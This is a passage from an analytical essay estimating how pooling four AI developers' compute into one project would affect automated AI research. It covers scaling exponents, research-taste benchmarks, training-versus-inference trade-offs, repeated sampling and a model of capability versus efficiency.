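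These gains can also be expressed as time. The frontier horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to the METR figures used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The table applies both estimates to several sizes of compute advantage.

| Compute advantage | Gain in time horizon | Time on the horizon trend | Gain on the capability scale | Time on the capability trend |
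|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 times | 3 months | 0.18 | 4 months |
| 4 times | 1.9 times | 4 months | 0.23 | 5 months |
| 10 times | 2.8 times | 6.5 months | 0.39 | 8 months |
| 100 times | 8.1 times | 13 months | 0.77 | 17 months |

A separate project would therefore reach the merged project's capability in four or five months, because its algorithms improve in the meantime. It would take ten months before it could do a training run of the same size.

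One participant in online debate about AI companies claimed that a hundredfold advantage in compute is crucial, a tenfold advantage matters about as much as technical brilliance, and a threefold advantage does not matter. The claim came with no data for these thresholds, and the two estimates contain no thresholds, since each doubling of compute adds the same amount. The estimates are still consistent with the claim on the order of magnitude. A fourfold advantage is worth a few months, which a well-run team could plausibly make up with better methods, and a hundredfold advantage is worth a year or more.

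### How much of the progress is due to compute

The same measurements can be used to divide past progress between compute and software. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software, a figure he takes from Whitfill and colleagues, and the other 54% to compute. He treats anything from 31% to 71% as plausible for software. This 46% is a different quantity from the exponent of 0.454. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone would have raised the frontier by about 0.3 a year, out of a total of 0.55, which is a software share of 54%. Their range for the contribution of algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5, or from under a fifth to nine tenths of the total.

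Both central estimates are therefore close to half, but neither is precise. Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they take the total improvement, subtract what compute should have produced, and credit the rest to software. If they underestimate the effect of compute, they credit software with too much. In the Llama 3.1 family, for example, capability rose by only 0.12 per unit of log compute, compared with 0.20 for Llama 2. The lower figure would imply that algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about twentyfold a year, and the higher one about fourfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result.

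The division also assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured gain depends on scale, so steady growth in compute may explain more of the progress than new discoveries do. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a ceiling of T², where T is training compute. Four times the compute would then raise the ceiling sixteenfold on whatever scale measures capability. They offer this as an illustration rather than an estimate, but it favours the merger because a larger run would get more out of ideas that every project already has. They also expect that a developer with fixed compute might look for algorithms suited to small runs, as academic groups do now, which could let a separate project recover part of the loss.

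Even a correctly measured software share does not mean that this part of progress would have happened without compute, because developers need compute to test new algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues build their forecast on this point. In their model, software progress comes from experiment compute, and a given percentage increase in R&D compute eventually raises the software level by about 0.95 times that percentage. They also consider a version in which researchers' labour contributes part of the effect. The merger quadruples both experiment compute and staff, so either version gives the same result for the four projects:

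- The larger run multiplies the horizon by 4^0.454, about 1.9.
- Better software eventually multiplies it by another 4^(0.95 × 0.454), about 1.8.
- The merged project ends with a horizon about 3.4 times that of one separate project.

About half of the gain, measured in doublings, comes from pooling the research, which does not require a merger. The split is rough because the 0.95 figure is an estimate for OpenAI alone, but much of the improvement in a pooled project's models would come from things other than the size of the run.

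### From capability to automated research

A project does not benefit from a longer time horizon unless its researchers have tasks of that length to hand over. Tadepalli supplies the missing step by treating AI research as a collection of tasks of different lengths. A model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The share of the work that only humans can do is then

human-only share ∝ horizon^−k

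where k describes how quickly long tasks become rare. He estimates k at 1.31, which means that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that humans still do. With a horizon 1.9 times longer, the merged project's model would automate about 56% of the remainder. If half of the research tasks still needed a human before the merger, about 22% would afterwards.

That would be a large gain from one fourfold run, but the value of k is weakly supported. Tadepalli estimated it from the 96 tasks that METR uses to measure horizons, which METR did not select to represent what AI researchers do. His range for k is 0.52 to 1.87, so the run could automate from 28% to 69% of the remaining work. At least one company, Anthropic, has better data. It has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only totals.

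METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, uses a different model and gives a much smaller benefit. In this model, the automated share of research rises along an S-shaped curve with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the software level. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. A run with four times the training compute would therefore take a project from 50% to between 58% and 72%. The human researchers can concentrate on the remaining work, so the project gains the equivalent of 20% to 76% more labour.

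Research speeds up by much less than that, because most of the weight in the model is on compute rather than labour. With Kwa's ranges, that much extra labour raises the pace of research by 2% to 22% if experiment compute stays the same. Even when nearly everything is automated, another fourfold increase raises it by only 3% to 38%. Kwa calls his parameters basically educated guesses, and says the link between effective compute and the automation of real tasks is one of the two main uncertainties in any such forecast.

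His model also leaves out research taste, so these figures would be too low if a larger training run greatly improved it.

### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents the AI Futures Model, the most developed attempt to quantify research taste. The model measures taste by how much more a researcher learns from each experiment than the median human researcher does. In the model, automating coding lets a project run its experiments faster, but the project then runs short of compute for experiments, and further acceleration has to come mainly from choosing better ones.

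The calculation begins with human researchers. The model assumes that someone at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment. One standard deviation is therefore worth a factor of about 1.53. An AI system's position on this scale rises by a fixed number of standard deviations, T, each time effective compute doubles. A fourfold run is two doublings, so it multiplies taste by

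3.7^(2T / 3.1)

The project's research effort is its taste multiplied by its experiment throughput, which is roughly how many experiments it can run. Software progress is proportional to research effort, so a 50% improvement in taste speeds up research by 50% if throughput stays the same.

The model's forecasts depend heavily on T, which no one has measured directly. The table shows the gain the fourfold run would give at several illustrative values of T.

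| Standard deviations gained per doubling (T) | Gain from a fourfold run | Effect on research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 standard deviations | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1 standard deviation | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 2 standard deviations | 2.3 times |
| 1.5 | 3 standard deviations | 3.5 times |

How often the model produces an explosion driven by taste alone helps show which rows are realistic. In such an explosion, better taste keeps speeding up software progress with no extra compute, which requires taste to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. This happens in 38% of simulations with one developer's parameters. If ideas become harder to find at a rate within METR's range, the threshold for an explosion lies somewhere between the second row and slightly beyond the last one, so a fourfold run would have to improve taste by a factor of between 1.5 and 4. In most of that developer's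 simulations, the improvement is below the threshold.

The merger would get this gain on top of the benefit from pooling everything else. In the AI Futures Model, quadrupling both labour and experiment compute raises throughput by a factor of 2 to 2.5. At a T of 0.5, the larger training run would multiply that by another 1.5, so most of the advantage would still come from the pooled labour and experiments. At a T of 1, the two contributions would be about equal.

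A project also gets the full gain only when its AI systems have better taste than its staff. In the model, AI systems replace the researchers they surpass, and the project's taste is the average of whoever remains. While the AI systems still have worse taste than most of the staff, improving them barely changes that average. A merger at that stage would improve taste only a little, but the same merger a few years later might improve it a lot.

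Evidence for these assumptions is thin. The developers say that only some of the parameters are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Their survey on whether each standard deviation of taste is worth the same factor has only 12 responses. The gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top was about the same as from the median to the top, with a ratio of 1.01 or 0.95 depending on the assumed number of researchers. That supports the exponential shape within the human range, though the developers give the result little weight. It is not evidence about AI systems far above that range. Nine standard deviations would correspond to experiments about fifty times as valuable as the median researcher's, and nobody knows whether such experiments exist. The model caps taste, so the gains from it eventually shrink.

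### Testing research taste

Researchers have only recently begun to test research taste directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

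Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice about 77% of the time. The models scored from 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 60% (Claude Fable 5), and guessing would score 50%. With so few pairs, a score can easily be off by ten points in either direction. Only Fable 5 beat chance by more than the expected noise, and only narrowly.

With more thinking time, Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Some errors occurred because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question. Better instructions may therefore close part of the gap to humans without a larger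 model.

The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, avoided this problem by judging choices by their outcomes. They collected records of AI agents working on software engineering and machine-learning research, and looked for points where two attempts at the same task took different directions, or where an agent later abandoned its choice for one that worked. A model sees the work up to that point and must pick the direction that turned out better. Their benchmark has 502 such choices, 112 of them from research. Each model sees every pair in both orders and must be right both times, so guessing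 scores 25%.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, and GPT-5.5 scored 59.5%. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy was 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible, but 21.0% when the answer became clear only after substantial further work. Research taste matters most in the second kind of decision. More reasoning made little difference, as going from the lowest to the highest setting changed Sol's score by −0.2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2.

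Some of those choices may be unpredictable. Two human reviewers who had seen the outcomes agreed with nearly all the labels. Their agreement confirms the labels but does not show that a good researcher would have chosen correctly in advance. The low score on late-evidence choices is therefore weaker evidence of poor taste than it appears.

Citations offer a third measure. In one test, models from late 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, compared the core ideas of 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models. The resulting ranking barely predicted how quickly the papers would gather citations, and weaker models did about as well as stronger ones. However, citations also reflect fame and fashion, and 38 papers is a small sample.

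Each of these tests isolates a single decision. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents two whole research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are consistent with AI systems being better at carrying out research than at judging it.

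### Comparing models of the same generation

None of this yet shows how much a larger training run would improve research taste. On Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step, Claude's score rose by 13 percentage points in five months, but the newer model had better algorithms and training data, and possibly more compute, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of compute. On the capability trends, a run with four times the compute is worth roughly five months of progress. Such a run might have raised the score by about as much if taste followed general capability, but that is a large assumption.

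Some evidence suggests that early research taste is at least partly separate from the planning involved in coding, whereas METR's simpler model treats it as an extension of that planning. Pan and colleagues compared the results of 11 models with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. They found a modest correlation of 0.63, so coding ability accounted for about 39% of the differences between models. The correlation was 0.37 on the engineering questions alone, where one would expect a closer match.

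A better comparison uses models of the same generation but different sizes, as Whitfill and colleagues did for time horizons. The TASTE results include three GPT-5.6 models released on the same day: Sol, Terra and Luna. All three scored 48% when predicting the researchers' judgement. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgement instead, Luna scored 56%, Sol 47% and Terra 41%. Among older Claude models, Haiku 4.5 scored 56% and Opus 4.5, released about six weeks later, scored 54%. Haiku's result depended partly on a few proposals that appear in many pairs.

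These comparisons show no sign that the bigger model in a generation has better taste, but with 92 pairs and scores near chance, they could not have detected a modest gain, such as five points. Baig and colleagues also do not give the sizes of the GPT-5.6 models. Smaller models may also have learned from larger ones through distillation, which would give them some of the larger model's taste without a training run of that size. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated the effect of compute.

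Test scores can also change without additional training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that newer methods improve a finished model by giving it more compute while it works on a problem. Comparisons between models therefore need to hold that compute fixed as well. Frontier developers could already run an informative experiment by training several sizes of one model on the same data with the same methods, then testing each on a few thousand research decisions with known outcomes.

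Pan and colleagues also found that training can improve taste directly. They gave a teacher model the known outcomes of past decisions, had it explain the better choice, and trained a student model on its reasoning. The student then made better decisions on tasks it had not seen and completed more of a separate set of software tasks. A project could use this method without a larger pre-training run. The scarce resource would be records of research attempts and their outcomes. The merged project would have a different kind of advantage here, because it could learn from the successes and failures of all four.

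## How many smaller copies equal one larger model

If each copy of the merged project's larger model takes twice as much compute to run, the project has half as many automated researchers as the four separate projects combined. Whether it gets more research done depends on how many smaller copies it takes to do the work of one larger copy. That number is below two for some research tasks and in the thousands for others.

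### Why a larger model costs more to run

To produce a token, a standard language model uses each of its N parameters about once, in a multiplication and an addition, so a token takes about 2N operations. Training takes three times as many per token, because the computer also has to work out how to correct each parameter. Under the recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues, four times the training compute goes with twice the parameters. The cost of running one copy therefore doubles too, and in general it grows with the square root of training compute C:

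cost per copy ∝ C^0.5

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, compared this rule with language models published since 2012 and found it roughly accurate, though with a lot of variation. GPT-3, for example, took 3 × 10^23 operations to train and takes 3 × 10^11 to produce a token, while the square root of the training figure is 5.5 × 10^11.

*Kinetics* (2025) objects that comparisons based on counting operations largely overlook memory access, since a chip has to fetch parameters and stored context before it can compute with them. The square-root rule also fails for mixture-of-experts models, because each token passes through only part of the network. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares two open models that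 OpenAI released on the same day. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, so by the rule it should need three times as much compute to run. But it uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion), though it needs 5.6 times as much memory to hold all its parameters. For models of this type, a larger run may therefore reduce the number of copies by less than the rule predicts, as long as memory is not the limit.

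### Training small models for longer

The recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues minimises training compute alone. A developer who expects to run a model heavily can save compute overall by training a smaller model on more text, a practice called overtraining. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, consider a developer who wants the quality of a standard 30-billion-parameter model and will run it for 10 trillion tokens. A 13.6-billion-parameter model reaches the same predicted quality with 2.84 times as much training text. Training it takes about 29% more compute, but running it takes 55% less per token, and total compute falls by 28%.

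Most developers now train models smaller than the standard recipe would give. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the size it would give. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. He thought OpenAI had probably also used distillation to make GPT-4o smaller.

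The square-root rule still holds for overtrained models if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. For a developer that always trains on, say, 500 tokens per parameter, four times the compute still doubles the size of the network. A different ratio would change that relationship, and a merged project could choose among several ways to use its fourfold compute.

| Use of four times the training compute | Parameters | Text | Cost per copy |
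|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network, same text | 4 times | unchanged | 4 times |
| Larger network and more text | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Same network, more text | unchanged | 4 times | unchanged |

Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters are an example of the first row, since Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens. The last row looks very attractive for a merger. If a model starts with the best balance of size and text, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts that quadrupling the text alone lowers the loss above the floor by about 18%, compared with 19% for increasing both size and text. The merged project would then have a better model and as many copies as the four projects combined.

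In practice the merged project would probably gain less. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, but more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary runs predicted. The merged project would also need four times as much good text, which may not exist.

### The break-even point

The following calculation is original arithmetic from the square-root rule, not a published result. Suppose K equal projects each have enough inference compute for n copies of their own model. Together they run K × n copies. If they merge and train one model with K times the compute, each copy costs √K times as much, so the merged project runs √K × n copies. Suppose also that the research done by one copy grows as training compute to the power a. Measured in units of what one small copy does:

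separate projects together: K × n
merged project: √K × K^a × n = K^(0.5 + a) × n

The merged project does more research than the separate projects combined only if a is greater than one half. This condition is the same whether two projects merge or ten. If four projects merge, the merged project has 2n copies, while the separate projects would have 4n between them, so each larger copy has to be worth more than two smaller ones.

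| Exponent a | Worth of one larger copy | Merged project's total | Four projects' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2n | 4n |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 2.8n | 4n |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4n | 4n |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | 5.7n | 4n |
| 1 | 4 | 8n | 4n |

The time-horizon exponent of 0.454 describes how long a task a model can complete, and a researcher who can handle tasks twice as long may be worth much more than two others, or hardly more than one. Putting that exponent in the first column therefore wouldn't show that the merger narrowly fails. In the AI Futures Model, a run with four times the compute doubles research taste if each doubling of compute adds about 0.8 standard deviations, but nobody has measured that figure either.

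The threshold also depends on how much compute each copy needs to run. If a copy's value grows as training compute to the power a, and the compute needed to run it grows as training compute to the power b, the merged project comes out ahead when a is greater than b. If the merged project only trains for longer, b is zero and any improvement is enough. If it puts all the extra compute into a larger network, b is one and each copy must be worth more than four smaller ones.

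The comparison so far is between the merged project and the four projects' combined research, which assumes that the four divide up the work and share every result. If they share nothing, each has only the results of its own n copies, and many of those results duplicate the other projects' findings. The merged project's 2n copies then do more research than any one of the four, even if the larger model is no better at research. If a is one half, the merged project does four times as much research as each. In a race between projects that keep their findings secret, the break-even exponent is therefore minus one half, which any useful model exceeds.

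The merged project could also keep the old model size and run 4n copies. The condition a > 1/2 is therefore better understood as a test of whether the project should use the larger model for its research, rather than whether merging helps.

### Exchange rates between training and inference

Researchers have also estimated the value of a larger model more directly, from how much extra inference compute a smaller model needs to match it. Villalobos and Atkinson collected the early evidence and reported the largest range over which each technique could trade between training and inference compute. The last column below converts these ranges to a fourfold gap in training compute, assuming the rate of exchange is constant over each range.

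| Technique | Tested on | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Inference equal to a fourfold training gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Language | 16 times | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| Searching ahead through possible moves | The board game Hex | 40 times | 40 times | 4 times |
| Pruning (removing parameters and retraining) | Images | 10 times | 10 times | 4 times |
| Repeated attempts, expensive check | Programming | 10 times | 28 times | 7.5 times |
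| Repeated attempts, cheap check | Programming | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 16 times |

When answers are easy to check, a developer can keep adding attempts for much longer before they stop helping, but the rate in this table is no better. Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the millionfold figure, because they had extrapolated to twice the range of their data and an easier mathematics test had levelled off. They suggested a rule of thumb for most language tasks, that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. They could not quantify the effect of chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and which is now the main way models use extra inference compute.

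Later estimates depend heavily on Villalobos and Atkinson's. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites them when he equates ten times the inference with 3 to 10 times the pre-training. For automated research, he adds that a project that gets its performance from a hundred times more inference per task can run only 1% as many copies as one that trained an equally capable model.

Ruiloba Portilla's analysis is a partly independent check. He grouped models by estimated training compute and compared how many tokens the best in each group used to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Those trained with about a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while the others needed 111,300. He reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, and describes it as the increase in inference compute needed to cut training compute by a factor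 of ten.

The ratio of his own counts is 14, not 25. It also needs correcting because he counts output tokens, which he acknowledges only approximate compute, since a token from a smaller model takes less compute to generate. By the square-root rule, a token from the larger model takes 3.2 times as much compute when the models' training compute differs by a factor of ten, and twice as much when it differs by a factor of four.

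| | Extra tokens for a tenfold gap | Extra compute for a tenfold gap | Extra tokens for a fourfold gap | Extra compute for a fourfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate | 25 times | 8 times | 7 times | 3.5 times |
| Rate from his token counts | 14 times | 4.5 times | 5 times | 2.5 times |

This is only one test, and it uses estimated training compute and mixes older and newer models, so the true rate could easily be twice as high or half as high. But if a smaller copy needs five to seven times as many tokens to reach the same result, one larger copy is worth five to seven smaller ones on that work, well above the break-even point of two.

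The exchange rate applies only to tasks that are difficult for the smaller model. If both models complete a task at the first attempt with equally long answers, the smaller one does it for half the price. A project's output therefore depends on its mix of tasks. The next table shows the merged project's output as a multiple of the combined output of the four separate projects. It assumes that the smaller model needs five times as many tokens on difficult tasks and no extra tokens on the rest, and that the separate projects divide the work perfectly.

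| Share of difficult tasks | Merged project, larger model only | Merged project, best model for each task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Using the larger model for everything is worthwhile if at least a quarter of the tasks are difficult. A merged project that also keeps a smaller model for routine work is ahead whatever share of the tasks is difficult, if we ignore the compute needed to train the second model. The project could reduce that compute by distilling the smaller model from the larger one.

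The exchange rate also affects how a project should divide its compute budget. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes a developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training compute cuts inference compute by nine tenths, the developer can serve the same users equally well with 10 units of each, about a fifth of the original total. In general, if β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the split that needs the least total compute puts α / (α + β) of the budget into training. That share is 59% at Villalobos and Atkinson's rate for repeated attempts with a resource-intensive check, and 40% at the corrected rate from Ruiloba Portilla's counts. The share does not depend on the size of the budget, so merging four projects is not in itself a reason to shift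 compute from running models to training them.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

The simplest way to use many cheap copies is to give them all the same problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, studied this method, known as repeated sampling or best-of-many:

1. The model writes many solutions independently, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that the solutions differ.
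2. A checker, such as a set of software tests or a program that verifies mathematical proofs, examines each solution.
3. The system keeps a solution that passes and discards the rest.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 51% chance of solving it within 14 attempts and a 90% chance within 45. This calculation holds for a single problem, and applying it to a model's average score gives far too optimistic results. Suppose a model solves half of all problems 20% of the time and never solves the others. Its average is 10%, so the calculation gives an 88% success rate after 20 attempts. The real rate is 49%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 50%.

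Brown and colleagues found that giving a model repeated attempts at a problem produced large gains when a checker could identify correct answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. With the same supporting software, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

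They also compared the two Llama 3 models at equal inference compute. The 8-billion-parameter model solved more problems on two sets of math word problems and on formal proofs, but the 70-billion-parameter model was almost always the better choice on competitive programming. Each token from the larger model takes about nine times as much compute, so this comparison puts the larger model at a greater disadvantage than the merger would under the square-root rule.

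A developer who plans to use repeated sampling should choose an overtrained model, meaning a smaller one trained on more data than usual. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the same training budget and the same inference budget per problem. In one setting, a model with 37 million parameters could make about 24 attempts with the compute that a model with 901 million needed for one. The best overtrained model did better on all eight tasks, for instance scoring 6.0% against 1.1% on spatial reasoning. But every model had fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and the study counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, as if a perfect checker were available. The results suggest that a merged project should overtrain too, but since the study only compared ways of using the same training budget,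 they don't show whether a quarter of that budget would have been enough.

Most of the benefit of extra attempts disappears without a good way to check which answers are correct. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by the 8-billion-parameter model from 100 to 10,000 on the harder set of word problems, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the two methods for choosing a final answer, majority vote and a second model that scored the candidates, often failed to select a correct one, and the larger of their two gains in accuracy was only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

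An imperfect checker causes a different problem, which Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured on short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Their checker was the ordinary set of tests for each task, and a much more thorough hidden set showed which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models more often wrote wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests. Suppose a small model writes a correct program 10% of the time and a wrong one that passes the tests 2% of the time. Then 83% of its accepted programs are correct, however many attempts it makes, so it can't match a larger model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt.

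More attempts can even do harm, because the problems that need many attempts are the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free compute. When the penalty exceeded the value of a correct program, the best number for some weak models was zero.

### Which research tasks have a reliable check

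Some research tasks are much easier to check than others. The ranking below is a judgement based on the kinds of checks available, since nobody has measured how many smaller copies equal one larger model on each task.

| Research task | Available check | Value of many cheap attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up existing code | Compare outputs and time the program | High |
| Proving a mathematical statement in formal language | Proof-checking software | High |
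| Fixing a bug | Software tests, which miss some errors | Moderate |
| Improving a training method | A small training run, which uses experiment compute | Moderate, and limited by the cost of runs |
| Explaining a surprising result | Further experiments and expert opinion | Low |
| Choosing a research direction | The outcome, months later | Very low |

Speeding up code is close to the ideal case for using many copies of a smaller model. A slow or broken attempt can be discarded with little loss, and the programs that work can be ranked objectively by timing them. Anthropic's test, in which Claude models speed up the training code of a small model, is an example. A project with many copies of a smaller model should be able to compete on such tasks if its correctness tests are thorough enough to catch programs that are fast because they skip part of the work.

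Extra copies of a smaller model help least with choosing a research direction. A thousand copies can propose a thousand directions, but picking one takes research taste, which the smaller model may lack. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for a checker, because even experienced researchers often disagree about proposals, as they did in the TASTE study. Running all the proposed projects would show which is best, but every extra proposal would require more experiments.

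Training methods fall in between. An automated researcher can test a change on a small model and measure the loss, so the check is objective. But each test takes compute, and if it tests a thousand ideas, the best-scoring one may have come out ahead by luck. A larger model that proposes ten good ideas therefore saves experiments as well as tokens. The exchange rates leave out the saved experiments because they count only the compute used to run the model.

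Even within code optimisation, the value of separate attempts depends on the size of the job. *Infrathon* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 six tasks in speeding up AI software. Each model worked either in one long run or in two or four shorter independent runs with the same total GPU time, and only the best short run counted. On operators, the small routines that carry out single mathematical steps, the best of four short runs reached 102.6% of the long run's performance. The long run won all four comparisons on whole systems and nine of twelve overall. The three exceptions were all Claude's, on both operator tasks and one other. These results show that several short runs are a poor replacement for one long run on large, connected jobs, even with an objective score. They do not show how a smaller model would have done, because each comparison kept the model fixed.

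### Plateaus and long tasks

A smaller model can also use its extra compute to work for longer on a single attempt. Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores level off after a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, though newer models go further before this happens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, warn that some apparent plateaus come from the test setup. Their team, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave frontier models budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on several tests, including research-level mathematics and work in a computer terminal. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, so small-budget tests can hide much of the difference between better and worse models.

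Splitting the budget among parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks in which a model changes files or programs as it works. Most AI research is like the latter. An independent copy starts from scratch, so it has to repeat all the preparatory work before it reaches the point where the last one failed.

The two gpt-oss models give some direct evidence on the effect of size. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from additional tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, where the smaller model already did well, the smaller one gained more. Across the tests that Ruiloba Portilla compared, the larger model's advantage per extra token tended to be greatest on the hardest ones. Each model's gain per token is estimated from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the exact ratios mean little. The pattern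 fits Erdil's prediction that small models do better on a very limited inference budget and larger ones overtake them as the budget grows, because small models may lose track of long contexts or miss complex patterns.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 71 long research and engineering tasks with automatic scoring, such as optimising GPU code and developing models. Average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 over the recorded part of the runs, but the share of models still improving on a typical task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. Some models had made most of their gains early, so levelling off is not always a sign of weakness. Models with similar early scores also diverged as they used more compute, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did on formal mathematics. The paper does not compare models by size, so its results show that extra compute helps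 some models more than others, but not that training compute is the reason.

Larger models may do better on long tasks partly because they are more reliable at each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a task that repeats one easy step many times, with the plan and the knowledge needed supplied. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but larger ones stayed accurate for far more steps. Small differences in reliability compound over many steps, so a model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time. At 1,000 steps, the better model still succeeds 37% of the time, while the other would need about 23,000 attempts on average for one success.

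That calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never notices them. If a checker instead examines the work after every 100 steps and sends back only the parts that fail, the smaller model needs an average of 2.7 attempts at each part and the larger one needs 1.1. The difference in the amount of work shrinks from several thousand times to about 2.5 times. With the larger model costing twice as much per token, the two would then cost nearly the same. A separate project could therefore recover much of the merged project's advantage by building good intermediate checks, but only for research that it knows how to divide into parts it can verify.

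## Tasks beyond a weaker model, and duplicated research

The exchange rates between smaller and larger models apply only if the smaller one eventually succeeds when given enough attempts. On some research tasks it may never succeed, and a separate project gains nothing on those tasks by running more copies of it. Even on tasks that the smaller model can do, extra copies may repeat work that other copies have already done.

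### Capability and efficiency

Most economic models of AI research add up all research effort into a single number. A researcher who is half as good counts as half a researcher, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

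Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of improvement. Capability, written α, is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all. Efficiency is how much they produce per unit of inference compute on those tasks. More efficiency has the same effect as a larger research staff, while more capability lets AI systems take over work that only humans could do before. If an AI system gets better at a task it can already do, Tadepalli counts this as efficiency, because he treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task.

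Suppose a project has L human researchers and an amount X of AI labour, measured in the human researchers it could replace on tasks it can do. If the project divides both among the tasks as well as possible, its research capacity is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula holds while α is below X / (L + X). Above that point, AI labour is spread over so many tasks that humans also work on the automated ones, and R is L + X. σ describes how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. When σ is zero, the extra work doesn't help at all, and the task with the least labour determines the rate of progress. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy, because nobody has estimated σ for AI research.

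Since (σ−1)/σ is negative, the AI term shrinks towards zero as X grows. What remains is a ceiling that no number of copies can exceed:

L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

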